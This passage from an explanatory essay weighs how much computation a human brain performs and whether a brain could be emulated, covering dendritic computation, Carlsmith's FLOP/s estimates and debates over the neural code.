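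Other philosophers defend medium independence. Gualtiero Piccinini points to artificial networks that model the visual system well without any of its chemistry. Zoe Drayson accepts that the properties of neurons affect how a brain processes information, but argues that a computation is by definition something other materials could carry out. Chirimuuta replies that this assumes the brain carries out a formal computation, and that brains evolved without that purpose, whereas engineers built computers for it. Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "computation", and settling it would not change the number of operations an emulation needs.

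Chirimuuta also expects that humanlike general intelligence will require a breakthrough in bioengineering or in new kinds of inorganic hardware. This is harder to defend given what digital systems can already do. It is more plausible that such a breakthrough is needed to match the brain's adaptability and robustness while using as little energy as the brain does. *The cost of unmodeled biological complexity in artificial neural networks* describes the engineer's position that a network needs only the structures that let it do its task, whether or not a brain has them.

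The modern theory most similar to Bell's argument is what Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru call biological computationalism. They hold that a brain's processes at different scales cannot be separated, and that brains work this way because it saves energy. Brains also compute with both continuous quantities and discrete events such as spikes. According to Neuroscience News' *Consciousness May Require a New Kind of Computation*, building a machine with a genuine mind may therefore require a system whose software and hardware are not neatly separate.

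Bell drew his conclusion about computing in general, but Milinkovic and Aru are mainly concerned with consciousness. Their theory, as described in Closer to Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism*, is that the physical properties of living tissue are part of the computations that can support conscious experience. This gives a reason to doubt that an emulation would feel anything, which matters for Kurzweil because he hoped to go on living as one. The theory gives no strong reason to expect that the emulation would behave differently from the original brain, since a digital computer can approximate continuous quantities very closely, as it does in a weather forecast.

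## How much computation a single neuron performs

In their counting estimates, Kurzweil and Bostrom assigned a fixed amount of calculation to each synapse and none to the branches between the synapses and the cell body. They treated a neuron as a unit that adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. If the branches do calculations of their own, a neuron is more like a small network, and the estimates omitted those calculations. Unlike most of the chemical objection, this was one that physiologists could soon test on living cells and modellers could express in operations per second.

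### What happens in the branches

Rall's equations treat a dendrite as a leaky cable. A voltage change at a synapse spreads along the branch in both directions, leaks through the membrane, and becomes smaller and slower on its way to the cell body. *Local processors* (2026), a review of dendrites and AI, describes the traditional view that grew out of this model, in which dendrites filter and add up their inputs, and synapses far from the cell body have less influence than near ones.

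Even a passive cable adds its inputs only approximately. An excitatory synapse pushes the voltage towards a ceiling about 70 millivolts above its resting level, and the push weakens as the voltage rises. If one synapse conducts half as well as the leaks in the membrane around it, it raises the local voltage by a third of the 70 millivolts, or about 23. A second, identical synapse at the same spot brings the total to 35 millivolts, rather than the 47 that exact addition would give. If the two synapses were on separate branches, their effects would add almost perfectly, so the result depends on where inputs arrive as well as how many there are.

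The effect of an inhibitory synapse also depends on its position. In the early 1980s Christof Koch and his colleagues calculated that an inhibitory synapse lying between an excitatory synapse and the cell body can cancel the excitatory signal while hardly affecting other branches. This amounts to the logical operation "A and not B", where A is the excitatory input and B the inhibitory one.

Dendrites also have voltage-sensitive channels, including those of the NMDA receptor, which can make the response to several inputs together larger than the sum of the responses to each alone. If a dozen or so neighbouring synapses on a thin branch are active at nearly the same time, their combined voltage opens some NMDA channels, the current through these raises the voltage further, and more channels open. This produces a local spike, which can last far longer than the spike in the axon. The same inputs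 scattered over the whole dendritic tree might produce no local spike. The branch therefore acts as a coincidence detector for inputs that are close together in both space and time.

When a neuron fires, the spike also spreads back from the cell body into the dendrites, where it can combine with new input. Pyramidal neurons are the main excitatory cells of the cortex. In the large ones in the cortex's fifth layer, some dendritic branches surround the cell body and others form a tuft near the surface of the brain. Shai, Anastassiou and colleagues (2015), in *Physiology of Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex*, recorded from such cells and built a detailed model of them. In the model, simultaneous input to both sets of branches changed how rapidly the cell fired, so a burst of spikes could signal that the inputs had coincided.

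Neuroscientists knew about most of these mechanisms by 2000. Koch covered them in his 1999 textbook, *Biophysics of Computation*, and Michael Häusser, Nelson Spruston and Greg Stuart reviewed the recordings in *Science* in 2000. Bartlett Mel had been proposing since 1992 that clusters of synapses on a dendrite work together. In 1998 he and two colleagues suggested that dendrites might explain how certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a line at one angle wherever it falls within their field of view. The usual explanation required a layer of simpler cells feeding into each of these cells. It was still unclear how much these mechanisms mattered in a working brain, and in *Dendrites* (2003) Häusser and Mel still asked whether dendrites were a bug or a feature.

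These researchers were writing about how cells work, and it was Kurzweil who applied the idea to forecasting when computers would match a brain. According to Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Kurzweil in 2005 allowed 1,000 calculations for each spike arriving at a synapse, to cover nonlinear interactions in dendrites. This gave him an upper estimate of 10¹⁹ calculations per second for simulating a personality. That is 500 times his 1999 figure and would delay his forecast by nine years if computing power doubled yearly.

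### A neuron as a two-layer network

The clearest description of what dendrites might add came from Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*. They simulated a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and activated dozens of its synapses in many different arrangements. They found that a short formula predicted how fast the simulated cell would fire:

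firing rate = g( Σᵢ aᵢ · s( Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ ) )

Here xᵢⱼ is the activity of synapse j on branch i, and wᵢⱼ is the synapse's strength. Each branch adds up its own inputs and passes the sum through an S-shaped function s, which stays low for small sums, climbs steeply and then levels off. The cell body adds up the results from several dozen branches, weighting each by its influence aᵢ, and applies a similar function g to the total. Without s, the formula reduces to a single sum and a single threshold, the model of a neuron used in the counting estimates.

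A small example shows what the extra layer can do. Suppose a neuron has four inputs, which signal red, blue, ball and cube. It should fire for a red ball or a blue cube, but not for a red cube or a blue ball. For a neuron with one threshold θ, the strengths of the inputs would have to satisfy four conditions:

- red + ball ≥ θ
- blue + cube ≥ θ
- red + cube < θ
- blue + ball < θ

Adding the first two conditions shows that the four strengths sum to at least 2θ, but adding the last two shows that they sum to less than 2θ, so no choice of strengths can satisfy all four conditions.

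A neuron with two branches can do this easily. One branch receives the inputs for red and ball, the other receives those for blue and cube, and each branch sends a signal only if both of its inputs are active. The cell fires if either branch sends a signal.

| Object | Active inputs on branch 1 | Active inputs on branch 2 | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball | 2 | 0 | Fires |
| Blue cube | 0 | 2 | Fires |
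| Red cube | 1 | 1 | Silent |
| Blue ball | 1 | 1 | Silent |

Every object activates two inputs, so a neuron that only counted active inputs could not tell the objects apart. The two-branch neuron, however, fires by mistake when a red cube and a blue ball are in view together, because all four inputs are active. This is a small instance of the binding problem that troubled Horgan.

The two-layer formula accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in the simulated cell's firing rate. But a one-layer formula accounted for 82 per cent, so most of the variation could be predicted without including any dendritic computation. Poirazi and colleagues limited their conclusion to neural codes that depend on average firing rates, because if exact timing matters, the formula leaves out information the brain uses.

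The following year, physiologists tested the idea on living pyramidal neurons from rat cortex by stimulating two spots on the same thin dendrite or on different ones. The response to inputs close together on one branch followed the S-shaped curve the model predicted. Inputs on different branches added linearly, also as predicted, but inputs far apart on the same branch did too, which means a branch is not quite the single unit that the formula treats it as.

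*Challenging the point neuron dogma* (2019) extended the two-layer description to inhibitory basket cells. In simulated basket cells, some dendrites amplified groups of inputs and others damped them, so the two-layer network representing the cell needed two kinds of branch.

### Recordings from human dendrites

All this evidence came from rodents or simulations. Surgeons treating epilepsy or tumours sometimes remove healthy-looking cortex, and laboratories can keep slices of it alive long enough to record from single human neurons. *Are Human Dendrites Different?* (Fişek and Häusser, 2020) describes the first recordings made by attaching fine glass pipettes directly to the dendrites of human cortical neurons. Two groups made these recordings, and both found that the dendrites were electrically excitable.

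One of these groups, led by Albert Gidon and Matthew Larkum in Berlin, recorded simultaneously from the cell body and main dendrite of pyramidal neurons from the second and third layers of the cortex. They found a kind of calcium spike in the dendrites that nobody had described before. It was largest when the stimulus just reached the threshold and shrank as the stimulus grew stronger. Most of the tissue came from epilepsy patients, but *Active Dendrites and Local Field Potentials* (2021) notes that the spikes also appeared in tissue from tumour patients, which makes them less likely to be a symptom of epilepsy.

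A response that shrinks with stronger input makes it possible to compute exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* (2024) notes that the first artificial neural networks, called perceptrons, could not compute it. Each input alone has to reach the threshold, but the two together must stay below it. Even the two-layer formula cannot do this with excitatory synapses alone, because more input always produces at least as much output. In the human dendrite, one input can trigger a large spike and two together a weak one.

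Gidon and his colleagues built this into a detailed model of the cell. In the model, the main dendrite performed XOR, the cell body fired if one or more of its inputs reached threshold, and the thin branches needed several inputs at once. They had measured the spike in living tissue but only simulated the XOR. *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* (2026) describes a model in which calcium channels made the response rise and then fall as more synapses were activated, but the dendrite performed XOR only when the inputs were suitably timed. Without the channels, the voltage rose until it levelled off.

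The discovery that a single human neuron can compute XOR is a smaller problem for forecasts of brain-equivalent computers than it sounds. XOR is famous in the history of AI because a perceptron cannot compute it, but a computer does it in one instruction, and about three simple artificial neurons can do it together. The discovery is good evidence that one human neuron can do the work of several simple units, but not that it does the work of a million.

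The difference in size between human and rodent neurons also matters little for an estimate in powers of ten. According to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* (2026), the dendrites of a human pyramidal neuron in the upper layers have an average total length of 11.6 millimetres, compared with 5.5 in rodents. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, report that a modelled human cell could support about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, and a rat cell only 14. By one method of calculation, this gives the human cell about ten times the memory capacity. They think such differences may help to explain human cognition, but say it is uncertain whether all human neurons produce NMDA spikes.

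Experiments on brain slices cannot show how often dendritic spikes occur in a living brain. In one experiment on rats, which Carlsmith describes, dendrites spiked five times as often as cell bodies during sleep and ten times as often while the animals explored. Spikes use a lot of energy, so it would be surprising if they served no purpose. But they may help with learning or strengthen signals from distant synapses, neither of which requires an elaborate calculation.

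### Imitating one cell with a deep network

A more direct way to measure a neuron's complexity is to see how large an artificial network must be to imitate it. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London did this in "Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks", published in *Neuron* in 2021 after a 2020 draft. They fed random spikes into the synapses of a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron from the fifth layer of rat cortex, and recorded its voltage and spikes every millisecond. Then they trained networks to predict this output from recent inputs.

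A network with seven layers of 128 units each predicted the voltage at the cell body with a typical error of 0.71 millivolts, capturing 94.6 per cent of the variation. Given one moment with a spike and one without, it rated the moment with the spike as more likely to contain one about 99 per cent of the time. When Beniaguev, Segev and London removed the NMDA receptors' dependence on voltage, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Most of the difficulty therefore came from these receptors acting together with the shape of the dendritic tree.

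The seven layers do not contradict the two layers in the earlier model. *Dendrites and Efficiency* (2023) points out that earlier studies had tried to reproduce a cell's firing rate averaged over time. Beniaguev and his colleagues tried to predict the timing of each spike to the millisecond, which is much harder.

Carlsmith estimated how much computing this network needs. Its first layer looks at 1,278 synaptic inputs over 35 time steps and connects them to 128 units, which takes 1,278 × 35 × 128, or about 5.7 million multiplications, each followed by an addition. The other six layers need about 3.4 million more. The network repeats all this every millisecond, so one neuron takes

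9.2 million × 2 × 1,000 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

For 100 billion neurons the total is 2 × 10²¹, which is 100,000 times Kurzweil's 1999 estimate and 20 million times Moravec's. If computing power doubles every two years, this higher total would delay a brain-equivalent computer by 33 years compared with Kurzweil's estimate and by 49 compared with Moravec's. About two million of the H100 chips that Nvidia began selling in 2022 could perform that much computation, ignoring the time they would lose passing data to one another.

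*Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* (2023) notes that Beniaguev's networks came close to their best performance with only four layers. This makes the neuron seem less deep but does little to reduce the computation, because most of the arithmetic is in the first layer. Removing three of the later layers and leaving the rest unchanged would cut the arithmetic by about a fifth. However, Ido Aizenbud and his colleagues reported in 2024 that networks of a given size imitated human neurons less accurately than rat neurons. Shapira and colleagues, several of whom worked on that study, take this to mean that human cells perform more complex computations.

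There are good reasons to treat 2 × 10²¹ as an upper estimate for a cell of this kind. Beniaguev and his colleagues showed only that their network was big enough, and they said a smaller one might do as well. They also required the network to match individual spikes, which the brain may not need, and they used random inputs, whereas a real neuron receives patterns produced by other neurons and by the world. A group led by Balázs Ujfalussy supplied a detailed model of a pyramidal cell with inputs resembling those in a living animal. They predicted the model's voltage with more than 90 per cent accuracy by adding the inputs and applying one nonlinear function for the whole dendritic tree.

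It is less safe to call 2 × 10²¹ an upper limit on what a real neuron does, because the network imitated another computer model, and nobody can yet record from all the synapses of a living neuron to check that model's accuracy.

Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed settling part of the question by training a living pyramidal neuron on a task that their network could learn, such as telling handwritten digits apart. Success would be strong evidence that a neuron can do far more than a simple unit. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that the training could succeed.

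### Carlsmith's estimate for the whole brain

Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher, wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization now called Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than thirty experts to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any task a human brain can perform, given the right software. He did not require the software to resemble a brain or reproduce a particular person, so his estimate is for brain-equivalent computation, not brain emulation.

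He gave most weight to a mechanistic estimate, which adds up the computation needed for signals at synapses, for determining when each neuron fires, for learning, and for everything else.

For the synapses, he multiplied their number, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, by an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. He based this low rate mostly on the brain's limited energy supply. By one calculation, an average of 1.8 spikes per second in cortical neurons would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He allowed between one and 100 operations for each arriving spike. One is enough to add the synapse's strength to the cell's voltage, and 100 would also cover changes in the synapse's response over time and undiscovered processes. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

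For firing decisions, the answer depends on how detailed a model of the neuron one needs:

| Model of the neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial network, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 13,000 | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, without dendrites | 1.2 million | 10¹⁷ |
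| Beniaguev's deep network | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Detailed simulation of a cell with dendrites (very rough) | 10¹³ | 10²⁴ |

Carlsmith took the first three rows as his range. He thought even Hodgkin and Huxley's equations were probably more than a machine would need to match the brain's abilities, and that a substantial fraction, perhaps a majority, of computational neuroscientists with an opinion would agree. But he said dendritic computation was probably the largest source of uncertainty about firing decisions.

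His main argument against attributing much extra computation to dendrites is based on how they branch. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, an addition takes one operation and a nonlinear function takes ten. Without dendrites, the neuron needs 1,000 additions and one nonlinear function, or 1,010 operations. If ten branches each handle 100 inputs and pass the results to the cell body, the total is 1,120. The branches make the neuron much more capable but add only 11 per cent more operations. A tree cannot have more branching points than inputs, so even the most elaborate dendrites would raise the total by a factor of about eleven.

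The argument works only if the program processes every synapse at every time step. Carlsmith's own figure for synapses counts an operation only when a spike arrives, and he acknowledged the problem. If each synapse receives one spike per second, 1,000 synapses together receive about one per millisecond, so adding up their input takes about one operation per millisecond. If 100 branches each recalculate a ten-step function every millisecond, they use 1,000 operations, and the dendrites account for most of the computation. A program might avoid this by skipping inactive branches. Whether that would lose anything important depends on how long the effects of earlier inputs last, and the NMDA receptor's effects last a long time for a neuron.

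Much like Kurzweil, Carlsmith treated chemical signals as important to what the brain does but requiring little computation. He added that cells release some of them rarely. By one estimate, a nerve ending needs about 400 spikes to release a single packet of some peptides. He thought that including glial cells, which use far less energy than neurons, would less than double the total computation.

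He was less confident about learning. The simplest rules for changing a synapse take three to five operations, and he allowed up to 100 operations for each arriving spike. But Konrad Kording, who worked on the microprocessor study, suggested that the brain might also learn by adjusting its ion channels, which greatly outnumber its synapses.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s was a plausible range. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, and saw a less than 10 per cent chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹. Coefficient Giving still publishes the report, with a note that some of its content may be out of date.

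Nearly all the estimates from around 2000 fall within this range. Moravec's is near the bottom, Bostrom's upper figure is at the top, and Kurzweil's and Sandberg's are between those two. Merkle's are also within the range, except that his estimate from the retina starts slightly below it. Thagard's is far above it, at 10²³ in his own paper and 10²¹ in Carlsmith's list of earlier estimates.

The agreement makes the estimates based on counting synapses look better than they were, because two errors partly cancelled. The people who made them ignored dendrites, which pushed the estimates down, but most also assumed that neurons fire far more often than they do, which pushed them up. If a connection receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second, Kurzweil's 200 calculations per second per connection amount to between 200 and 2,000 for every spike. That is more than the most Carlsmith allows, and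 more than enough to cover some computation in the dendrites.

Moravec based his estimate on the retina's output, so computation in retinal dendrites cannot raise it. But Carlsmith notes that some prominent kinds of dendritic computation do not occur in the retina. If cortical neurons use them heavily, a cubic centimetre of cortex may do more computation than a cubic centimetre of retina, and Moravec's estimate, which he scaled up by volume, would be too low.

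### Complicated parts with a simple job

A neuron, like the retina and the 6502 processor, may take far more computation to simulate than its function requires. Carlsmith illustrates this with the V100, an Nvidia AI chip that has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at roughly a billion cycles per second. Counting one operation per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 200,000 times the chip's real capacity of about 10¹⁴. Overestimating a neuron's computation by the same factor would account for the whole gap between Beniaguev's network and Kurzweil's estimate.

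Some neurons seem to perform a simple calculation through complicated electrical activity. Locusts have a neuron that helps them jump away from approaching objects, and biologists think the currents in its dendrites and cell body multiply two numbers by adding their logarithms. Simulating those currents is laborious, but a programmer who knows what they compute can write a program that multiplies the two numbers directly.

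In the cortex, too, complicated machinery may keep a neuron's overall behavior simple. In 1994 Koch and two colleagues proposed that active channels in dendrites amplify distant inputs and make them add up more evenly. On that view, the channels partly correct the distortions of a passive cable, and the whole cell behaves more like the simple unit in the counting estimates.

In *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, Moldwin and Segev (2020) used the perceptron learning rule to train a detailed model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, with all its nonlinear channels, to sort up to 2,000 patterns into two groups. The model did about as well as an ordinary perceptron. Segev had also worked on the seven-layer network, and the two results are compatible because a cell can do a perceptron's job even if it takes a deep network to imitate the cell. The experiment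 does not show that the cell can do only that job.

Carlsmith argues that the size of the seven-layer network that imitates a neuron measures how hard the neuron is to predict, which may have little to do with how useful the neuron's calculations are. Predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, for example, even though the hurricane cannot do what the supercomputer does.

Physics gives some support to this view. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, and Sandberg calculated that a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most 1.6 × 10²² bits per second. The most detailed simulation in the table would need 10²⁴ FLOP/s, and each operation involves many bits. Unless the brain computes in some way that avoids erasing information, most of that arithmetic must therefore come from describing a cell in numbers rather than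 from work the cell does. Carlsmith did not consider the limit certain, but he thought the brain's abilities were unlikely to require more computation than it allows.

The argument from simple jobs helps much less with emulation than with brain-equivalent computation or reverse engineering. Replacing the locust's neuron with a multiplication requires knowing that it multiplies, and nobody knows what most neurons in the human cortex compute. Eve Marder, who studied the circuit that controls a lobster's stomach, told Carlsmith that one has to know what a circuit is doing to know which details matter. Someone copying a brain without that knowledge would have to include the dendrites, and perhaps run something like the seven-layer network for every cell.

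## Whether a brain can be copied before its code is understood

Kurzweil hoped that a brain could be copied before its code was understood. He wrote in 1999 that "we don't need to understand all of it", but also that people would need to understand "the salient information-processing mechanisms". Ray thought he was ambivalent on this critical point.

Horgan was more definite, arguing in essays after *The Undiscovered Mind* that nobody would upload a mind into a computer until neuroscientists had deciphered the neural code. Physiologists in the 1990s were still arguing about one of the code's most basic rules, whether the exact timing of spikes matters.

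### Counting spikes or timing them

In the 1920s the British physiologist Edgar Adrian recorded from single sensory neurons and found that a stronger stimulus makes them fire faster. If that is the whole code, only the number of spikes in a given period matters. Physiologists call this a rate code. In a temporal code, the gaps between spikes carry information too.

Thagard's two neurons, which produce 10101 and 11100 over five moments, fire the same number of times but in different patterns, and a pattern can carry more information than a count. A neuron that either fires or stays silent in each of five time slots can produce 2⁵ = 32 patterns but only six counts, from zero to five. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The pattern can therefore carry up to log₂ 32 = 5 bits, and the count at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6. Over a hundred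 one-millisecond slots, the pattern can carry up to 100 bits and the count at most about 6.7, because only 101 counts are possible.

A real neuron carries less than this, because a pattern is informative only if the same stimulus tends to bring it back. Strong, Koberle and colleagues (1996), in *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains*, showed how to measure the information without first deciding which features of the spikes matter. Experimenters measure how varied a neuron's patterns are during a long, changing stimulus. Then they repeat the stimulus many times, measure how much the pattern at a given moment varies between repeats, and subtract this from the first figure. Suppose the neuron in the example uses all 32 patterns equally often (5 bits), but any one stimulus produces one of eight patterns at random (3 bits). Each pattern then carries two bits about the stimulus.

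Physiologists also disagreed about how many neurons it takes to represent something. In the 1980s they found cells in monkeys' motor cortex that each fire fastest when the hand moves in one preferred direction, and more slowly the further the movement turns away from it. One cell's firing rate is ambiguous, because a movement 40 degrees to the left of its preferred direction produces the same rate as one 40 degrees to the right. Adding a second cell with a different preferred direction removes the ambiguity, and a large population gives the direction quite accurately.

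The other extreme was the "grandmother cell", a neuron reserved for a single person or thing. Most theorists had dismissed the idea, but Koch and the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried found something close to it in epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. In Discover magazine, Horgan (2004) described a neuron in one patient's amygdala that fired only for three images of Bill Clinton: a line drawing, a portrait and a group photograph. A few dozen electrodes would almost never hit a single cell among billions, so the patient probably had many like it, and some may also have responded to things that nobody showed the patient.

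### Why cortical neurons fire irregularly

Much of the argument about timing arose because neurons in the cortex of an awake animal fire irregularly even when the stimulus is steady. The same kind of neuron fires at regular intervals when it receives a steady current in a laboratory dish. The irregularity might be noise, in which case the brain has to rely on spike counts, or it might carry information that physiologists could not decode.

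Softky and Koch (1993), in *The Highly Irregular Firing of Cortical Cells Is Inconsistent with Temporal Integration*, measured how irregularly neurons fire in macaques, using recordings that two other laboratories had made from the primary visual cortex and a motion-processing area. They divided the standard deviation of the gaps between spikes by the average gap, which gives 0 for a perfectly regular neuron and 1 for one that fires at random. A changing firing rate would by itself raise this ratio, so they sorted each cell's gaps into ten groups by how fast the cell was firing at the time. The 249 cells mostly scored between 0.5 and 1.

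The standard model of a neuron could not produce such high scores. If a cell counts inputs that arrive at random and fires on every Nth one, the irregularities average out and its score is 1/√N, or 0.1 with 100 inputs per spike. Softky and Koch also got low scores from models in which the voltage leaks away, and from a detailed simulation of a cat's pyramidal cell. The simulated cell fired irregularly only when they added strong active currents to its outer dendrites. It then responded to inputs that arrived within about a millisecond of each other, instead of adding up inputs over a longer period. They did not test whether the timing of the spikes carried information, but a cell like this would at least be sensitive to that timing.

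Shadlen and Newsome (1998), in *The Variable Discharge of Cortical Neurons*, explained the irregularity without precise timing. A cortical neuron has between 3,000 and 10,000 synapses, about 85 per cent of them excitatory, and 10 to 40 excitatory spikes within 10 to 20 milliseconds are enough to make it fire. If even 100 of its inputs were active, it would fire at 200 spikes a second or more, close to its maximum, and could not respond in a graded way. They proposed that inhibition cancels most of the excitation, so the voltage wanders and crosses the threshold at irregular moments. In their model, nobody could recover the detailed timing of the inputs from the timing of the output. In an earlier exchange with Softky, Shadlen and Newsome (1995) had compared the precise pattern of a neuron's spikes to the pattern of tea leaves at the bottom of a cup.

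A brain can tolerate this much noise if enough neurons carry the same signal, and Shadlen and Newsome suggested groups of 50 to 100. If 100 neurons each fire 50 times a second, they produce about 100 spikes in 20 milliseconds. That total varies by chance by about √100, or 10 spikes, which is ten per cent. A single neuron would take two seconds to give an equally precise estimate, which is too long for an animal that has to dodge something.

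Their main example was a neuron in the motion area of a monkey that watched the same two-second display of moving dots 210 times. The neuron's firing rate swung between about 15 and 220 spikes a second, and it rose and fell at the same moments on every showing, but the individual spikes came at different times. In one tenth of a second when the rate was fairly steady, the neuron fired 12.8 times on average, with a variance of 8.2, and the gaps between spikes scored 0.72 on the scale from perfectly regular to random. This is good evidence that single spikes in that area are noisy. But the neuron could change its rate within ten milliseconds, and a rate code that changes so quickly is much closer to a temporal code than the rate code Adrian described.

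Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, showed that the noise in spike timing does not come from the mechanism that produces spikes. They injected current into neurons in slices of rat cortex after blocking the synapses with drugs. When the current was steady, the first spike came at nearly the same time on every trial, but by the end of 0.9 seconds the timing varied by about 31 milliseconds. When they repeated an identical current that fluctuated like real synaptic input, nearly all the spikes fell within about a millisecond of the same moments on each trial. A cortical neuron can therefore time its spikes precisely if its input changes quickly. In a living brain, however, the input also passes through synapses, which often fail to release any neurotransmitter. Mainen and Sejnowski also acknowledged that their results do not prove that the brain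 uses this precision.

A similar experiment supported the other half of Softky and Koch's case. *Input synchrony and the irregular firing of cortical neurons* (1998) reports that neurons in slices fired as irregularly as they do in a waking brain when artificial currents imitated inputs arriving together, but not when the currents imitated many independent inputs. Synchronous inputs could be a signal or a side effect of neurons sharing many of the same connections.

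The case for timing was strongest near the sense organs. In *Spikes* (1997), Fred Rieke, David Warland, Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and William Bialek tried to reconstruct a stimulus from the spikes it caused in a neuron. Shalizi's review, *Cells That Go ping, or, The Value of the Three-Bit Spike*, explains that a simple linear filter estimated the stimulus well, and that a more complicated one was hardly better. The neurons carried two or three bits per spike, and between about 50 and more than 300 bits per second. Rieke and his colleagues also calculated the most information that spikes at a given average rate could carry. Cells from a salamander's retina reached at least 20 per cent of that limit, most others about half, and the one type of cell they tested with natural stimuli about 90 per cent.

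These results would be hard to repeat in most of the human cortex, because the experimenter has to know what kind of thing a neuron represents before trying to reconstruct it. Even for the well-studied motion detectors of flies, *Neural Coding of Natural Stimuli* (Nemenman, Lewen and colleagues, 2008) described a "persistent controversy" about whether precise timing matters. Koch doubted that there was a single answer. He pointed out that speech sounds change within a tiny fraction of a second while smells come and go slowly, so hearing and smell are unlikely to use the same code.

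### Horgan's condition for uploading

Horgan centred his case against uploading on this uncertainty. In *The Consciousness Conundrum*, an essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Horgan (2008) contrasted the confidence of computer specialists with the doubts of people who studied brains. *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, his 2016 update for Scientific American, states that uploading will be impossible unless someone cracks the neural code, the hardest problem in science.

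Horgan (2008) was less gloomy about when the code might be understood. In *Changing My Mind About the Mind-Body Problem*, he told Edge that he had been a "hard-core mysterian" a decade earlier but could now imagine a solution in the form of a neural code. He was "cautiously optimistic" that scientists would crack it within a few decades. Brain scanners had improved, and researchers were building implants that could exchange signals with thousands of neurons at once. He expected a solution to resemble quantum mechanics, which still puzzles people but lets physicists predict and control physical systems. If that forecast is right, Horgan's condition delays uploading by a few decades but does not rule it out.

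Horgan used "neural code" much more broadly than the physiologists did. In his 2016 essay, it means the software that turns spikes and other processes into perceptions, memories, meanings and intentions. Settling the argument about spike timing would leave nearly all of that unexplained. Reverse engineering the brain clearly requires cracking the code in this sense. Horgan needed a further argument to show that brain emulation does too, and he took it from Steven Rose, a neurobiologist at the Open University.

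Rose imagined a "cerebroscope" that records everything happening in his brain, at every scale, as he watches a red bus come down the street. Scientists with this record still could not tell what he was feeling, because his reaction depends on his past, including a day in childhood when a bus nearly ran him over. They would need his entire neural and hormonal history, his experiences, and some knowledge of his society. Horgan concluded that a mind is too complex to extract from a brain and transfer to another medium.

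The conclusion doesn't follow, because Rose's example shows how hard it would be to read a mind, and copying one doesn't require reading it. The childhood accident can affect how Rose reacts today only through the traces it left in his brain and body. If an emulation included those traces, it would react to the bus as he does, even if nobody could find them or tell what they meant. The example does show that the traces could be anywhere, so anyone who leaves something out of the copy can't be sure it was unimportant.

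Gerald Edelman, who won a Nobel prize for work on antibodies before turning to the brain, raised a different objection, which Horgan reported in 2008. Edelman said that every brain is unique and constantly changes with experience, and that the same stimulus never produces the same set of signals twice.

Experimenters had already measured this kind of uniqueness in flies. In *Universality and individuality in a neural code*, Schneidman, Brenner and colleagues showed the same film to nine flies and recorded from H1, a motion-sensitive neuron that biologists can identify in every fly. The neuron's average firing rate ranged from 22 to 63 spikes a second across the flies. Someone who knew a fly's own code could get an average of 92.3 bits per second from its spikes, while someone who had only a code averaged over all nine flies could get 64. The averaged code therefore recovered about 70 per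 cent of the information, and much of the rest lay in spike patterns whose meaning differed from fly to fly. Human brains presumably differ more from one another, because they learn far more than flies do.

That matters little to researchers who scan the person's own brain to emulate it. The brain's constant change is a bigger difficulty. An emulation has to change as the original would have, or it will never form a new memory, and a scan of each synapse's strength at one moment does not show how experience will alter it. Researchers would have to learn the rules for these changes from living tissue, which takes a lot of biology but does not require knowing what any synapse's strength represents.

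### Which details to keep, and how to check the copy

Kurzweil's two remarks are compatible if they refer to different kinds of understanding. A person can copy a book in a language they cannot read, as long as they can tell letters from stains. Similarly, the enthusiasts who simulated the 6502 processor only had to understand the transistor.

Theodore Berger, a biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California, tried something similar with brain tissue. According to Horgan, he spent more than a decade stimulating slices of rat hippocampus, recording the responses and designing chips to turn the same inputs into the same outputs. He stressed that this was very different from recognizing the memory of someone's grandmother in a series of impulses. That would take a "dictionary" from neural patterns to memories, which nobody had. In 2018 Berger and colleagues reported a test in epilepsy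 patients. They still had no dictionary, but they fitted a model of this kind to each patient's hippocampus and stimulated the tissue with the patterns the model predicted. Scores on memory tests improved by about 35 per cent.

Berger did need to know something about the code, however. The cells he studied were very sensitive to the timing of incoming pulses, so a chip that matched only their firing rates would have been a bad copy. He expected an imperfect chip to be good enough because "the rest of the brain will adapt around it", but an emulated brain has no healthy tissue around it to make up for mistakes.

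In 2013, when Europe and the United States were starting large brain projects, Horgan wrote in Scientific American's *Do Big New Brain Projects Make Sense When We Don't Even Know the "Neural Code"?* that neuroscientists "don't know what to include in a simulation and what to leave out". He compared their models to the palm-frond aeroplanes that some Pacific islanders built after the Second World War, which looked roughly right but could not fly. Since the simulations of the time did not see, remember or decide anything, nobody could tell whether they had captured what matters about a brain.

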